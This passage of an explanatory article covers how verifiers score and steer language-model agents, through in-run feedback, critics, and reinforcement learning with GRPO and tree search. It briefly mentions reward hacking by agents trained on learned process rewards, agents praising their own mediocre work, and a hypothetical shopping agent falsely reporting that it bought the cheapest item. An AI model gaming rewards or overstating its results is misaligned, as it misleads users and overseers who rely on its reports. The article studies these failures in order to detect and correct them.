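# Verifiers that steer language-model agents: scalar rewards, text feedback and tree search over actions

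## What a verifier is and how it reaches a running agent

A language-model agent is a large language model that works on a task by acting in an environment such as a web browser, a desktop or a code repository. The model reads the current screen or file, issues a click or a command, reads the result, and repeats this until it declares the task finished or runs out of steps. A verifier is a program or model that judges what the agent does. Developers use verifiers to score agents on benchmarks and to select training examples. A verifier can also steer an agent if its judgement arrives early enough to change the agent's behaviour.

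### The agent and the phone case

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the cheapest opaque phone case in an online shop, a task similar to one in *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025). A state is what the environment shows at one moment, such as a screenshot of the search results. An action is one thing the agent does, such as typing a query or clicking a product. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each next action. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model's weights together with the text and images in its context, so retraining the model or adding a sentence to its context changes the policy.

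In the notation of Andrade and colleagues, the agent at step $t$ samples an action $a_t = \pi(s_{p:t}, q)$, where $\pi$ is the policy, $q$ is the task and $s_{p:t}$ are the states from step $p$ to step $t$. The environment then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$. The trajectory $\tau_{p:t} = (s_p, a_p, \ldots, s_t, a_t)$ is the record of states and actions over all or part of an attempt.

Papers define a single action differently. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) treats a complete model response, including its reasoning and any tool call, as one action. Guan, Liu and colleagues, in *Search, Verify and Feedback* (2024), treat each token (a word or fragment of a word) as an action. Scoring every action can therefore mean making a few judgements per task or many thousands.

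A plausible mistake is for the agent to search for "opaque phone case", buy the first result, and report that it bought the cheapest one without sorting the results by price. Every screenshot would look like competent shopping, but the run would succeed only if there were no cheaper opaque case further down the list, which the agent never checked.

### The verifier as a function

In the definition of Andrade and colleagues, a verifier $r$ takes a trajectory $\tau$ and a task $q$ and returns a pair:

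$$r(\tau, q) = (u, v), \qquad u \in \mathbb{R}, \quad v \in \mathcal{V} \ \text{or} \ v = \emptyset$$

Here $u$ is the score, which can be any real number, and $v$ is an output in some other form, mainly text, from the set $\mathcal{V}$ of possible outputs. $\emptyset$ covers the case where there is no such output. A verifier thus takes a task and a trajectory and returns a number, with or without text. For the phone case, it might return a scalar reward of 0 together with the text feedback "the results were not sorted by price, so a cheaper case may exist".

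Other definitions differ mostly in the verifier's output. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, want two scores and a diagnostic report that locates each failure in the trajectory. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, let the verifier abstain when the evidence is inconclusive. Guan and colleagues also count rankings of several candidates as output, though scoring each candidate separately also produces a ranking.

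### Scripts and models

The definition does not specify how the function computes its score. Guan and colleagues distinguish program-based verifiers, which apply fixed rules and always give the same verdict on the same input, from model-based verifiers, which adapt to each case but introduce uncertainty.

The oracle verifier is the program-based kind that matters most for agents. It is a benchmark's own script, with privileged access to the environment, and researchers treat its verdict as the truth. In the phone example, such a script could read the shop's order records and check whether the purchase matches the product that the task's author listed as cheapest. Three benchmarks supply most of the oracles in this field. *WebArena* (2023) has 812 tasks on working copies of websites. *Surfer 2* (2025) lists six of these sites, including a shop. The related VisualWebArena has 910 web tasks,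 many of which combine text with images, and OSWorld has 369 tasks in ordinary desktop applications.

These "oracle" scripts do not all work the same way. *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026) describes two kinds of check in WebArena. For questions, the script compares the agent's answer with required strings, and sometimes a language model decides whether a differently worded answer matches. For tasks that change something, a program inspects the final page or the site's database.

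Oracles are also sometimes wrong. Andrade and colleagues found that the original VisualWebArena scripts accepted only 58% of the runs that human labelers counted as successes. After their repairs, the scripts accepted 92%. Some scripts also accepted failures, occasionally giving full marks to an agent that had done nothing when a task had no valid target. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a human audit of OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld. The audit found no false passes, but about 35 of the runs that the scripts had failed were real successes. The reasons included ambiguous instructions and valid routes to the goal that the scripts did not cover.

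A model-based verifier needs no access to the shop's database. In the simplest version, a developer prompts a multimodal model with the task, the screenshots and actions, and a set of criteria, and a short piece of code converts the reply into a score. Andrade and colleagues ask for one of three labels (success, partial success or failure) and score success as 1 and the other two as 0. A developer can instead train a model specifically to judge. Guan and colleagues expect this to make the model more accurate on the kind of task it trained on and less dependable on others. In a hybrid approach, a model writes a checking script for each task. The script is deterministic once written, but Sun and colleagues point out that it may query a part of the application that does not show whether the agent completed the task.

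### Outcomes and steps

An outcome verifier judges a finished attempt. A process verifier, which many papers call a process reward model, judges single steps or partial attempts. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the two kinds of reward, the outcome reward is 1 if the verifier finds the final answer correct and 0 otherwise. The process reward adds up a score for each of the $T$ intermediate steps:

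$$R_{\text{proc}} = r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_T$$

Each score $r_t$ depends on the problem and all steps through step $t$. If the agent buys a case that is too expensive, an outcome verifier returns 0 for the entire purchase, which doesn't show that the mistake was one click on the results page. A process verifier could have given that click a low score at the time.

It is hard to know what score a step should get. Process verifiers developed first in mathematics, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a way to label steps there without people. A model samples $N$ continuations from a partial solution, and the step's score is the fraction that reach the known answer. This fraction estimates the chance of success from that point, so the scores estimate a value function. Doing the same for the phone case would mean restoring the shop to the same page and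 finishing the purchase $N$ times, which is feasible in a simulated shop but hardly feasible in a real one.

*VeriGate* (2026) describes a trade-off between how often a reward signal arrives and how far it can be trusted. An outcome reward is sparse but hard to cheat if the check behind it is sound. A process reward model gives a signal at every step, but because it is learned, it is open to reward hacking, in which the agent raises its score without doing the task better.

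Rosset and colleagues use "process" in a somewhat different sense, for the quality of execution over a finished run. Their verifier writes a list of criteria for the task and computes the share of available points that the run earned. An agent that finds the right product but can't add it to the cart because of a login wall gets an outcome score of 0 but full process credit, since the obstacle was outside its control. A run can also reach the right outcome through a poor process. In one VisualWebArena run, Andrade and colleagues' agent had to buy the least expensive canvas print with grapes. It searched and bought the first result without checking that it was the cheapest, and the oracle accepted the purchase. When the first result happens to be the cheapest, an outcome verifier should accept the purchase, but a process verifier has good reason to deduct points for the missing check.

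Even the outcome is partly a matter of judgement. Rosset and colleagues ask whether "a reasonable user" would consider the task done. In their view, such a user would accept a price rounded from $5.95 to $6 but not an unrequested warranty in the order.

### From finished runs to running ones

A verifier is used offline when it judges runs after they end. Benchmark scoring is the standard case. Andrade and colleagues also count it as offline use when successful runs are selected for fine-tuning, or when the agent writes itself a note about a judged attempt and reads it before the next one. A verifier is used online when its output influences the policy while the agent is working. Sun and colleagues instead call a verifier "online" if it can inspect the live machine, although it does so only after the attempt is over. Online uses differ in when the verifier acts, and this timing matters a good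 deal for the phone case.

A verifier can first intervene before the agent takes a step. The agent proposes several actions on the results page, such as clicking the first case, opening the sort menu, or filtering by material. The verifier scores them, and the system executes the best. A good ranking would put opening the sort menu ahead of clicking the first case. A tree search extends this by trying an action, scoring the resulting state, and backtracking (returning the environment to an earlier state) if another branch looks better. Guan and colleagues call such methods verifier-guided because the agent never sees the scores. Placing an order is a destructive action, meaning one whose effect cannot readily be reversed. Once the agent has paid, ranking the next click does not help much, and a search can return to the results page only if it can also undo the order.

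Feedback within a run gives the agent information after one or more steps. In the VisualWebArena experiments of Andrade and colleagues, the verifier runs when the agent issues its stop action. If it judges the task incomplete, it writes an explanation, the system appends this to the agent's context, and the agent continues within a limit of 30 steps. An outcome verifier can thus work online, because the stop action need not end the run. On OSWorld they also tried a check every five steps, because the agent could quickly reach states that were hard to recover from. Our shopper, told at the end that it never compared prices, can go back and sort the list. If it finds a cheaper case, it must then cancel the first order, or the user ends up with two. If the verifier had checked when the agent opened the first result, the agent could have compared prices before ordering and would have had nothing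 to cancel.

Weight updates act between runs. After the agent finishes, the system scores the trajectory and adjusts the model so that actions from high-scoring runs become more probable and actions from low-scoring runs less probable. The update can't undo the purchase of the overpriced phone case, but it should improve the next attempt and later attempts at similar tasks. If a low-scoring run receives only a single outcome score, the update makes the sensible search query less probable along with the careless click, and it takes many runs to tell them apart.

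Whether this last use counts as online depends partly on the definition. Andrade and colleagues include updates to the policy's parameters where the verifier also steers the agent during execution. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, instead classify updates by when the benefit arrives. They count an update as improvement during deployment if it reaches the active system, but not if developers store the signal for a separate round of fine-tuning. A reinforcement-learning loop in which each score shapes the next run is a borderline case, but it depends on the verifier at least as heavily as the other uses do.

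### Two rates of error

Since a verifier can go wrong in two directions, one figure for its accuracy says little. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) the share of real failures that it rejects. Take invented counts for 100 attempts at the phone-case task:

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | 36 | 4 | 40 |
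| Real failure | 30 | 30 | 60 |

The TPR is 36/40, or 90%, and the TNR is 30/60, or 50%. The false positive rate, which is one minus the TNR, is also 50%. If a developer uses the verifier to warn agents, half of the failing agents get no warning, and four succeeding agents get one they did not need. *E-valuator* (2025) calls the rate of these needless warnings the false alarm rate, which is one minus the TPR, here 10%. If the developer instead uses the 66 accepted runs as training data, 30 of them are failures.

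Accuracy mixes the two rates in proportions that depend on the agent. If SR is the agent's success rate, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{SR} \cdot \text{TPR} + (1 - \text{SR}) \cdot \text{TNR}$$

which comes to 66% for the table. The OSWorld agent that Andrade and colleagues used succeeded on 22% of tasks. A "verifier" that rejected every one of its runs without looking would have an accuracy of 78% and be of no use to anybody.

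### Where no rule decides

In chess, the rules determine who has won. A proof checker such as Lean tests each step of a formal proof against the laws of logic. Much of programming can be checked in nearly the same way. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, runs tests in a separate container on a copy of the agent's work, and for most steps it gives a reward of 1 only if every check passes. Where such a rule exists, a developer can let an agent make thousands of attempts and score them all with little effort.

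Shopping tasks have no such rule outside a benchmark, where someone has written down the right answer in advance. Andrade and colleagues ask what "opaque enough" means and whether the agent has to sort by price. Requiring it to sort would reject an agent that had read every price on the page, but a lucky guess would pass if the rule checked only the purchase. Desktop tasks have a similar problem, since a document on the screen can show an edit that the agent never saved.

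A model therefore often has to act as the verifier, and it can judge wrongly. On OSWorld, Sun and colleagues found that a model shown the trajectory accepted 28% of failed runs, and that checking scripts written by a model accepted 26%. Andrade and colleagues report that model-based verifiers generally tend to approve flawed behaviour, which they call agreement bias. They still argue for using these models, because the models can often describe well how a task should go when asked beforehand, even when they fail to apply that knowledge in judging a run. But a verifier may also make the same mistakes as the agent. In one of their VisualWebArena runs, the agent and the verifier both miscounted the objects in a picture, and the verifier praised the wrong answer.

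## The case for correcting an agent during the run

An agent can often fix a mistake easily while the task is still open. If it has put the wrong phone case in the cart, for example, the agent can remove it. After the run, the user has to notice the error and either start over or accept the result. The main argument for online supervision is that a verifier can catch the error in time for the same run to succeed.

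The method also needs no training. A developer can prompt an existing model to act as the verifier and pass its comments to the agent as text, even without access to the agent's weights. Unlike a weight update, correction during the run can help with the user's current task.

In a 2026 engineering post, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that agents checking their own work tend to praise it confidently even when it is plainly mediocre. The post also reports that it was far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the working agent critical of itself. The evaluator is still a language model and still inclined to be generous, but a developer can keep adjusting its prompt without changing the agent.

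Andrade and colleagues name three conditions for correction during a run to work: the verifier must judge the run correctly, its feedback must be useful, and the agent must be able to act on it. They test all three together, because their main measure is whether the agent completes more tasks.

### The loop

In their VisualWebArena experiments, the loop runs as follows:

1. The agent works on the website until it issues its stop action, with an answer if the task asks for one.
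2. The system sends the verifier the task, the screenshots from the run and the action that followed each screenshot. Every clickable element carries a numbered box, so the verifier can tell which button the agent pressed.
3. The verifier writes out its reasoning, its label for the run and feedback on how to get closer to the goal.
4. If the verifier accepts the run, it ends there. If not, the system adds the agent's last response and the feedback to the agent's context, and the agent chooses a new action from the page where it tried to stop.
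5. The agent continues until it issues another stop action, which triggers another check, or until it runs out of steps.

The verifier's prompt tells it not to assume in advance that the work is right or wrong, to give most weight to the screenshots, and to ignore efficiency. It also lists the actions available to the agent, which should limit the advice to what the agent can do. The agent may disregard the feedback, since its prompt tells it to revise its response "if you deem appropriate". Andrade and colleagues also keep the agent's earlier reasoning and actions in its context, so that it can backtrack and avoid loops.

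### What a score can do and what words add

A bare score can only trigger something the system can already do, such as ending the run, trying again or making a new plan. Andrade and colleagues use a verifier this way in a simulation where a robot has to insert an L-shaped piece into a base and then hang a tool on it. A diffusion policy, which generates a sequence of movements by refining random noise, controls the arm. When the verifier labels the robot as off track, the policy generates a new sequence without receiving any text. In one run, at time step 260 of 700, the L-shaped piece was in place but the tool was not yet hanging from it, and the verifier labelled this a failure. The label is enough because the policy generates the new movements itself, and fresh noise makes the second attempt different from the first.

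A bare rejection is less useful to a language-model agent than feedback that identifies the error. If the agent reads the same page with the same context and samples without randomness, it will issue the same stop action again. Adding "the task is not complete" to its context would change that, but the agent would still have to guess which requirement it missed. In one VisualWebArena run, the agent found a product that closely matched the request but was not the cheapest. The verifier's feedback pointed this out, and the agent went back, sorted the results and chose the right item. With only a score of 0, it would have had no more reason to suspect the price than the product or the category.

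Developers disagree about how specific text feedback should be. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) uses a critic, a common name for a verifier that comments in words, to advise coding agents. The critic looks for major errors, such as an agent repeating a tool call that fails every time. For each category of error, it reports the evidence, a recovery strategy and whether the agent is still on track. It deliberately avoids naming concrete actions because the design assigns high-level planning to the critic and coding to the agent.

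*From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. Its critic is an agent that works in a copy of the environment and is instructed not to change anything. It checks the work against the live state of the application, writes a critique and gives a verdict. If the verdict is "incorrect", the critic adds a block of code as a better next step, and the agent is told to run it before continuing. In another variant, a supervisor alone picks the agent's next action.

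An agent that has to follow concrete instructions will also follow wrong ones, while general advice is easier to misunderstand. The read-only copy also lets the critic look for evidence that the run never produced. In the phone case example, the critic could sort the list by price to see whether there was a cheaper case. A verifier limited to the agent's screenshots can notice that the agent didn't compare prices, but it can't find out whether a cheaper case existed.

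### The online experiments of Andrade and colleagues

Andrade and colleagues compared each agent working alone with the same agent working with each of two verifiers. The ordinary verifier reasons step by step and then judges the run. Before looking at the run, the stricter one writes down how such a task is usually done. Both verifiers use Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025.

| | VisualWebArena | OSWorld | Robot tool task |
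|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Gemini 2.5 Flash | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Diffusion policy |
| Verifier runs | At each stop action | Every 5 steps | Every 20 time steps |
| After a rejection | Written feedback | Written feedback | New plan, no words |
| Limit | 30 steps | 50 steps | 700 time steps |
| Success, agent alone | 45% | 22% | 24% |
| Success, ordinary verifier | 46% | 24% | 16% |
| Success, stricter verifier | 54% | 27% | 32% |

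The VisualWebArena result is the strongest of the three. The gain of 9 percentage points, averaged over three runs, amounts to about 80 of the benchmark's 910 tasks. The same model acted as agent and verifier, so the improvement can't come from a more capable model giving the answers. The verifier also couldn't consult the benchmark's scripts, which determined the success rates. With the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, the rates were 36% for the agent alone, 36% with the ordinary verifier and 40% with the stricter one.

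Part of the gain may come from the extra steps an agent takes after a rejection. Without a verifier, an agent ends its run at the first stop action, even if it has 20 steps left. The ordinary verifier gives some evidence against this explanation, since it also sent agents back to work but raised success by only one point. However, it rejected fewer runs than the stricter verifier, so the two are not directly comparable. The main comparison does not include a verifier that rejects runs at random at the stricter one's rate, which would measure the effect of the extra steps, or one that rejects the same runs without explaining why, which would measure the effect of the explanations. With the stricter verifier, the agent also used 2.2 times as many tokens.

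On OSWorld the gain was about 5 points, or 18 of 369 tasks. UI-TARS is a small model specialised in operating graphical interfaces, and its verifier is a separate general-purpose model. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the verifier's knowledge of desktop software that the agent lacked. This is a good reason to use a verifier, but it makes the result weaker evidence that checking itself helps.

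The robot figures need more caution because each success rate comes from only 50 attempts. The policy succeeded 12 times unaided, 8 times with the ordinary verifier and 16 times with the stricter one. If the attempts are independent, the standard error of each difference from the unaided policy is 8 to 9 percentage points, about as large as the difference itself. With the ordinary verifier, fewer attempts completed both subtasks, but the share that completed at least one rose from 68% to 78%. Andrade and colleagues attribute the drop in full completions to excessive approval. There were 89 new plans with the ordinary verifier, compared with 88 without a verifier and 96 with the stricter one. Their explanation is plausible, but a difference of four successes could easily be chance.

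### When to call the verifier

The argument for early correction suggests calling the verifier often, particularly where the agent can delete files or place orders. Andrade and colleagues tested this by comparing a check every five steps with a check only at the stop action:

| Success rate | OSWorld | VisualWebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 21.7% | 45.0% |
| Ordinary verifier, at stop | 23.4% | 46.1% |
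| Ordinary verifier, every 5 steps | 24.3% | 46.9% |
| Stricter verifier, at stop | 24.9% | 54.0% |
| Stricter verifier, every 5 steps | 26.5% | 54.9% |

More frequent checks did better in all four comparisons, but only by 0.8 to 1.6 points. The largest difference, on OSWorld, is about six tasks. The effect there also varied a lot between applications. With the stricter verifier, more frequent checks raised success in the email program Thunderbird from 36% to 47%, but lowered it from 35% to 29% in the presentation program Impress and from 62% to 57% in the code editor VS Code. On VisualWebArena, choosing a stricter verifier mattered much more than calling the verifier more often.

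Frequent checks also create more opportunities for error. A run of 50 steps allows ten checks. Suppose that each one has a 10% chance of raising a needless warning in a run that is going well, and that the errors are independent. The chance of at least one needless warning is then

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

Real errors probably cluster in the same runs, which would lower this figure. Even so, a verifier accurate enough for a single final check may be too noisy for ten checks.

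Unfinished work is also harder to judge, because a missing result may only mean that the agent hasn't reached that step yet. Andrade and colleagues gave the robot's verifier an "in progress" label for this reason. In the run described above, the stricter verifier nevertheless labelled the scene a failure at time step 0 because the robot had not inserted the piece or hung the tool. Making a new plan at that point does no harm, but it might do harm to warn a web agent in writing, before its first click, that it had failed.

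*Steer, Don't Solve* also has its critic comment at a fixed interval of $k$ steps. In its status verdict, the critic separates minor errors from those that need intervention, so it can let imperfect but promising work continue. Once the agent passes step 100 of 150, the system also reminds it how many steps remain and advises it to submit its work soon.

The agent can also decide when to ask for feedback. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), it may consult a critic a limited number of times, and each observation includes the number of calls left. On a task of answering questions from hidden passages, the prompt has an instruction to treat the critique as advice and check it against the retrieved evidence. Later requests to the critic include its earlier critiques. Letting the agent choose when to ask avoids checks on easy steps, but the agent has to suspect that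 something is wrong. The shopper who believes that the first result is the cheapest has no reason to ask, so only a check that the system imposes would catch the mistake.

### Critics that comment on single actions

On the most frequent schedule, the verifier checks every action. A check before execution can stop a destructive action, such as placing an order, while a check afterwards can use the result as evidence.

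For checking an action before it runs, *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares two simple designs. In one, a model gives the proposed action a single quality score. In the other, it explains in words whether the action contributes to the task, whether it is feasible in the current interface, and whether it is efficient or redundant. The agent reads this explanation when it revises its choice. Buying the first phone case would do well on feasibility and efficiency but badly on contribution, a distinction that a single score can't express.

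*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) uses both kinds of check to generate training examples for agents that operate graphical interfaces. A "progress critic" looks at the proposed action, the current screen and the history, then returns a 0 or 1 with its reasoning. An "action critic" compares the screenshots before and after the action and decides whether it had the expected effect. On 200 sampled steps, the progress critic agreed with expert annotators 88.7% of the time and the action critic 90.6%. These figures are encouraging for single steps, but high overall agreement can hide missed errors if most steps are sound.

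Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenFC*, go further and let the supervisor rewrite the step. Their agent checks factual claims by searching the web and reading pages. From the second step on, the larger model GPT-5.1 reviews each step before execution:

$$(\delta_t, s_t) = C(c, s_{t-1}, o_{t-1}, \tilde{s}_t, t), \qquad \delta_t \in \{\text{Keep}, \text{Modify}\}$$

In this formula, $s$ is a step (a piece of reasoning with an action), not a state. The supervisor $C$ receives the claim with its date limit $c$, the previous step $s_{t-1}$, the observation $o_{t-1}$ from that step, the proposed step $\tilde{s}_t$ and the step number $t$. It returns a decision $\delta_t$ and the step $s_t$ that the system will execute. If the decision is Keep, $s_t$ equals $\tilde{s}_t$. If it is Modify, the supervisor corrects unsupported reasoning or a faulty tool call.

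The supervisor has no access to the correct verdict on the claim. When the agent tries to conclude without enough evidence, the supervisor rewrites the agent's reasoning, then lets the agent choose its action again, so the verdict still comes from the agent. Each executed step determines what the agent reads next, so changing one query can redirect the rest of the search.

*OpenFC* uses its supervisor only to build training data. Wang and colleagues kept 4,361 runs that reached the correct verdict and met their format rules, then used them to train a smaller model that works without supervision. That number doesn't measure how often the corrections helped, because the selection removed every run that still ended with the wrong verdict.

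### Separate graders at Anthropic

In-run feedback has also reached commercial products. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes a feature that lets a developer specify the desired result and write a rubric, a list of criteria for judging it. When the agent finishes a draft, the platform starts a grader in a separate context window, so that the agent's earlier choices do not influence it. The grader explains which criteria the draft meets or fails, and the agent revises. This can happen up to three times by default, or up to 20 if the developer raises the limit. The loop also ends if the rubric does not fit the task, for instance by contradicting the description.

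Nowicki and Bhat (2026), in *Outcomes*, show a complete run in which an agent had to write a brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars, covering seven topics. The grader, which uses the same model and tools as the agent, opened every cited page and looked for the quoted words. It rejected the first draft because the section on demand charges contained no figure and because the draft cited a news site for the net loss of the charging company EVgo. The rubric required an annual or quarterly report filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

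The grader also rejected the second draft, which cited a press release that the company had filed on the SEC's website. The third draft cited the right filing and passed, after about 13 minutes in total. The writer could hardly have learned from a score of six out of seven what was wrong with a source on the regulator's own site.

This result depended on the rubric as much as on the grader. Nowicki and Bhat warn that a grader approves everything by default, and they recommend criteria that require it to produce evidence, such as a page it has opened or a figure it has located. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) claims that task success improved by up to 10 points over a standard prompting loop. On internal benchmarks, it reports gains of 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint files. The announcement doesn't give the number of tasks or the success rates behind these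 gains, so outsiders can't check them.

The company's engineering post describes a more elaborate version for building software. An evaluator clicks through the running application as a user would, tests it against agreed criteria and sends detailed faults back to the coding agent. In one trial, the author asked for a program for making retro video games. An agent working alone produced an application that at first seemed to match the request, but the game did not respond to input. The system with an evaluator produced a playable game with some rough physics. It also cost over 20 times as much and included a planning agent that wrote a far more ambitious specification, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the evaluator.

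With Claude Opus 4.5, the evaluator checked the work after each stage. In a later version using the more capable Opus 4.6, the author removed the stages and moved the evaluator to a single pass at the end. The evaluator was now unnecessary on tasks the new model could handle alone, but it still found real faults in the parts at the limit of the model's ability.

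## The case for training on the verifier's score

Written feedback helps only the run that receives it, because it is discarded with the rest of the context when the run ends. The next agent sent to buy a phone case may again buy the first result. A developer can carry warnings over as notes, but every note takes up context, and the agent has to apply it correctly each time. Training instead changes the agent's weights, so if it makes the agent more likely to sort by price before buying, that tendency persists in every later run without a reminder. The developer can also switch off the verifier once training is over.

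Training also means the verifier runs only on practice attempts, whereas a verifier that warns agents has to run for every user. But to train the agent, the developer needs access to the weights, an environment where the agent can fail many times without harm, and a score for every attempt. Where no benchmark script exists, a model has to supply the scores.

### From a score to a change in the weights

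Write $\theta$ for the model's weights and $R(\tau)$ for the verifier's score of an attempt $\tau$. Training tries to raise the expected score, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$, over the attempts that the agent makes. Nobody can calculate directly how a verdict would change if one weight moved slightly, because a website and a series of sampled clicks lie between the two. The policy gradient gets around this by using only the probabilities that the model gave to its own actions:

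$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_{1:t}, q)\right]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction to move the weights to make action $a_t$ more probable. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the action turned out than expected. The update makes the action more probable if $A_t$ is positive and less probable if it is negative, and the magnitude of $A_t$ determines how large the update is.

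The raw score would be a poor advantage. With scores of 0 and 1, failed attempts would change nothing, and a success on a task that the agent almost always completes would count as much as a rare success on a hard one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, therefore has the agent attempt the same task $G$ times from the same starting state and compares each score with the others:

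$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

Suppose the agent tries to buy the phone case eight times and the verifier accepts three attempts. The mean is 3/8 = 0.375, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625} \approx 0.484$. Each accepted attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each rejected one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ −0.77. If the verifier had accepted only one attempt, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so rare successes count for more.

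If all eight attempts get the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. Practice tasks therefore have to be neither too easy nor too hard. In *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*, Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026) generate new tasks after each round of training. They create harder variants of tasks that the agent mostly completes and simpler, single-skill variants of tasks that it mostly fails.

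Large updates are risky because the attempts come from the model as it was before the update. Implementations compare each token's new probability with its old one and stop moving the probability further in the same direction once the ratio leaves a fixed range. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent on its verifier's verdicts with a range of 0.80 to 1.28, so once a token has become 28% more probable, the same attempt no longer raises its probability. *VeriCUA* also adds a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

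### One score for thirty actions

In the simplest version, every action in an attempt gets the same advantage. Xue and colleagues train this way, and *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a computer-use agent trained the same way, with executable reward functions that check only the final state. If an accepted attempt at the phone case includes a pointless visit to the help page, the visit gets +1.29, as does every other action in the attempt. In a rejected attempt, a good query and a correct sort get −0.77, the same as the wrong purchase.

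Credit assignment means deciding which actions were responsible for a result. Giving every action in an attempt the same advantage assigns some credit and blame wrongly, but these errors average out over enough attempts. Sorting the list appears more often in accepted attempts than in rejected ones, so on balance it becomes more probable. In the last round of reinforcement learning for *Qwen-CUA*, whose largest model has 397 billion parameters, the smoothed training score rose from about 0.49 to 0.64 with a single advantage per attempt. A shared advantage can therefore work, but it requires many attempts, and each attempt at a computer task may take dozens of slow steps.

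One remedy is a learned value function, a model that estimates the chance of success from each state. The change in this estimate from one state to the next shows roughly what the action contributed. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *DigiRL*, combine it with the final verdict $r$. For every step $h$ before the last step $H$, their advantage comes to

$$A_h = \lambda^{H-h} r + \left(1 - \lambda^{H-h} r\right)\left[V(s_{h+1}) - V(s_h)\right]$$

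where $V$ is the value function and $\lambda$ is a constant that makes the verdict count for less the further a step lies from the end. In a rejected attempt $r$ is 0, which leaves only the change in value. To take invented numbers, if sorting the list raises the estimated chance of success from 0.3 to 0.6, the sort gets +0.3 even though the attempt later failed. Clicking the wrong case, which lowers the estimate to 0.2, gets −0.4. The weakness is that $V$ is itself a trained model, and a poorly fitted one assigns credit wrongly. The verdict alone has no such bias, but it is noisy, since a pop-up or a page that fails to load can spoil an attempt in which every action was sensible.

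A process verifier judges the steps directly. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model that gives an attempt an overall score and sorts each of its steps into one of nine classes. People decided what each class is worth. The reward for an attempt with $N$ steps is

$$R = S^{\text{traj}} + \frac{2}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} S^{\text{step}}_k$$

Only the average of the step scores is used, so they affect which attempts rank higher within a group, but all actions in an attempt still share one advantage. Wan and colleagues call this the weak form of a process reward and use it by default. The strong form adds each step's score to that step's advantage. Their own measurements are a reason for caution about the strong form. On a set of deliberately difficult attempts with human labels for every step, the model found only 33% of the faulty steps, and only 44.5%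 of the steps it flagged were faulty, so penalizing every flagged step would have penalized more sound steps than faulty ones.

### Branching attempts

Steps can be scored without a process verifier or a trained value function by sampling several continuations from the same point, as is done in mathematics. *TREEPS-RAG* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent that answers questions by searching a collection of texts. Each node in its tree is one step, made up of reasoning, a search query and the passages the query returned. A branch ends when the agent gives an answer, which scores 1 if it exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The value $V(n)$ of a step $n$ is the average score of all the answers that descend from it.

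A full tree would grow exponentially, so the system samples about eight new steps at each level, however many branches are open, and stops after four levels. It compares sibling searches by the overlap of the passages they found, groups similar ones, and continues from one search in each group, keeping at most two per parent. This takes about as much computation as eight separate attempts.

The advantage of a step compares its value with the average for the whole question and with the value of the step before it:

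$$A(n) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|L(n)|}}\left[\big(V(n) - V(\text{root})\big) + \big(V(n) - V(\text{parent})\big)\right]$$

$L(n)$ is the set of answers below the step. Dividing by the square root of the number of answers reduces the weight of early steps, which appear in many attempts and would otherwise be counted repeatedly.

In a tree with eight answers, three of them right, $V(\text{root})$ is 0.375, as in the phone-case example. Opening search X leads to four answers, three of them right, and opening search Y leads to four wrong ones. X gets (0.375 + 0.375)/2 ≈ +0.38 and Y gets −0.38. If X then splits into two follow-up searches with two answers each, the one with two right answers gets +0.62 and the one with a single right answer gets −0.09. The second score is negative because the search's share of right answers, 0.5, is above the root's 0.375 but further below X's 0.75. A right answer therefore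 no longer gives every step leading to it a positive score.

On seven question-answering benchmarks, the method beat ordinary GRPO, which gives each attempt a single score, in nearly every comparison. The largest margins come from comparisons with published figures from a different training set-up, so they are the least informative. When Zhang and colleagues trained both methods on the same data with the same budget, average accuracy rose from 47.0% to 48.7% with an 8-billion-parameter model and from 47.7% to 49.1% with a 4-billion-parameter model. When they kept the tree but used one advantage per attempt, the smaller model's accuracy fell to 46.7%. The step advantages therefore account for the modest improvement.

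Branching is easy in this setting because the state is only text, so the system can continue from any earlier point without restoring a shopping website or a desktop.

### Whether the verifier has to check each step

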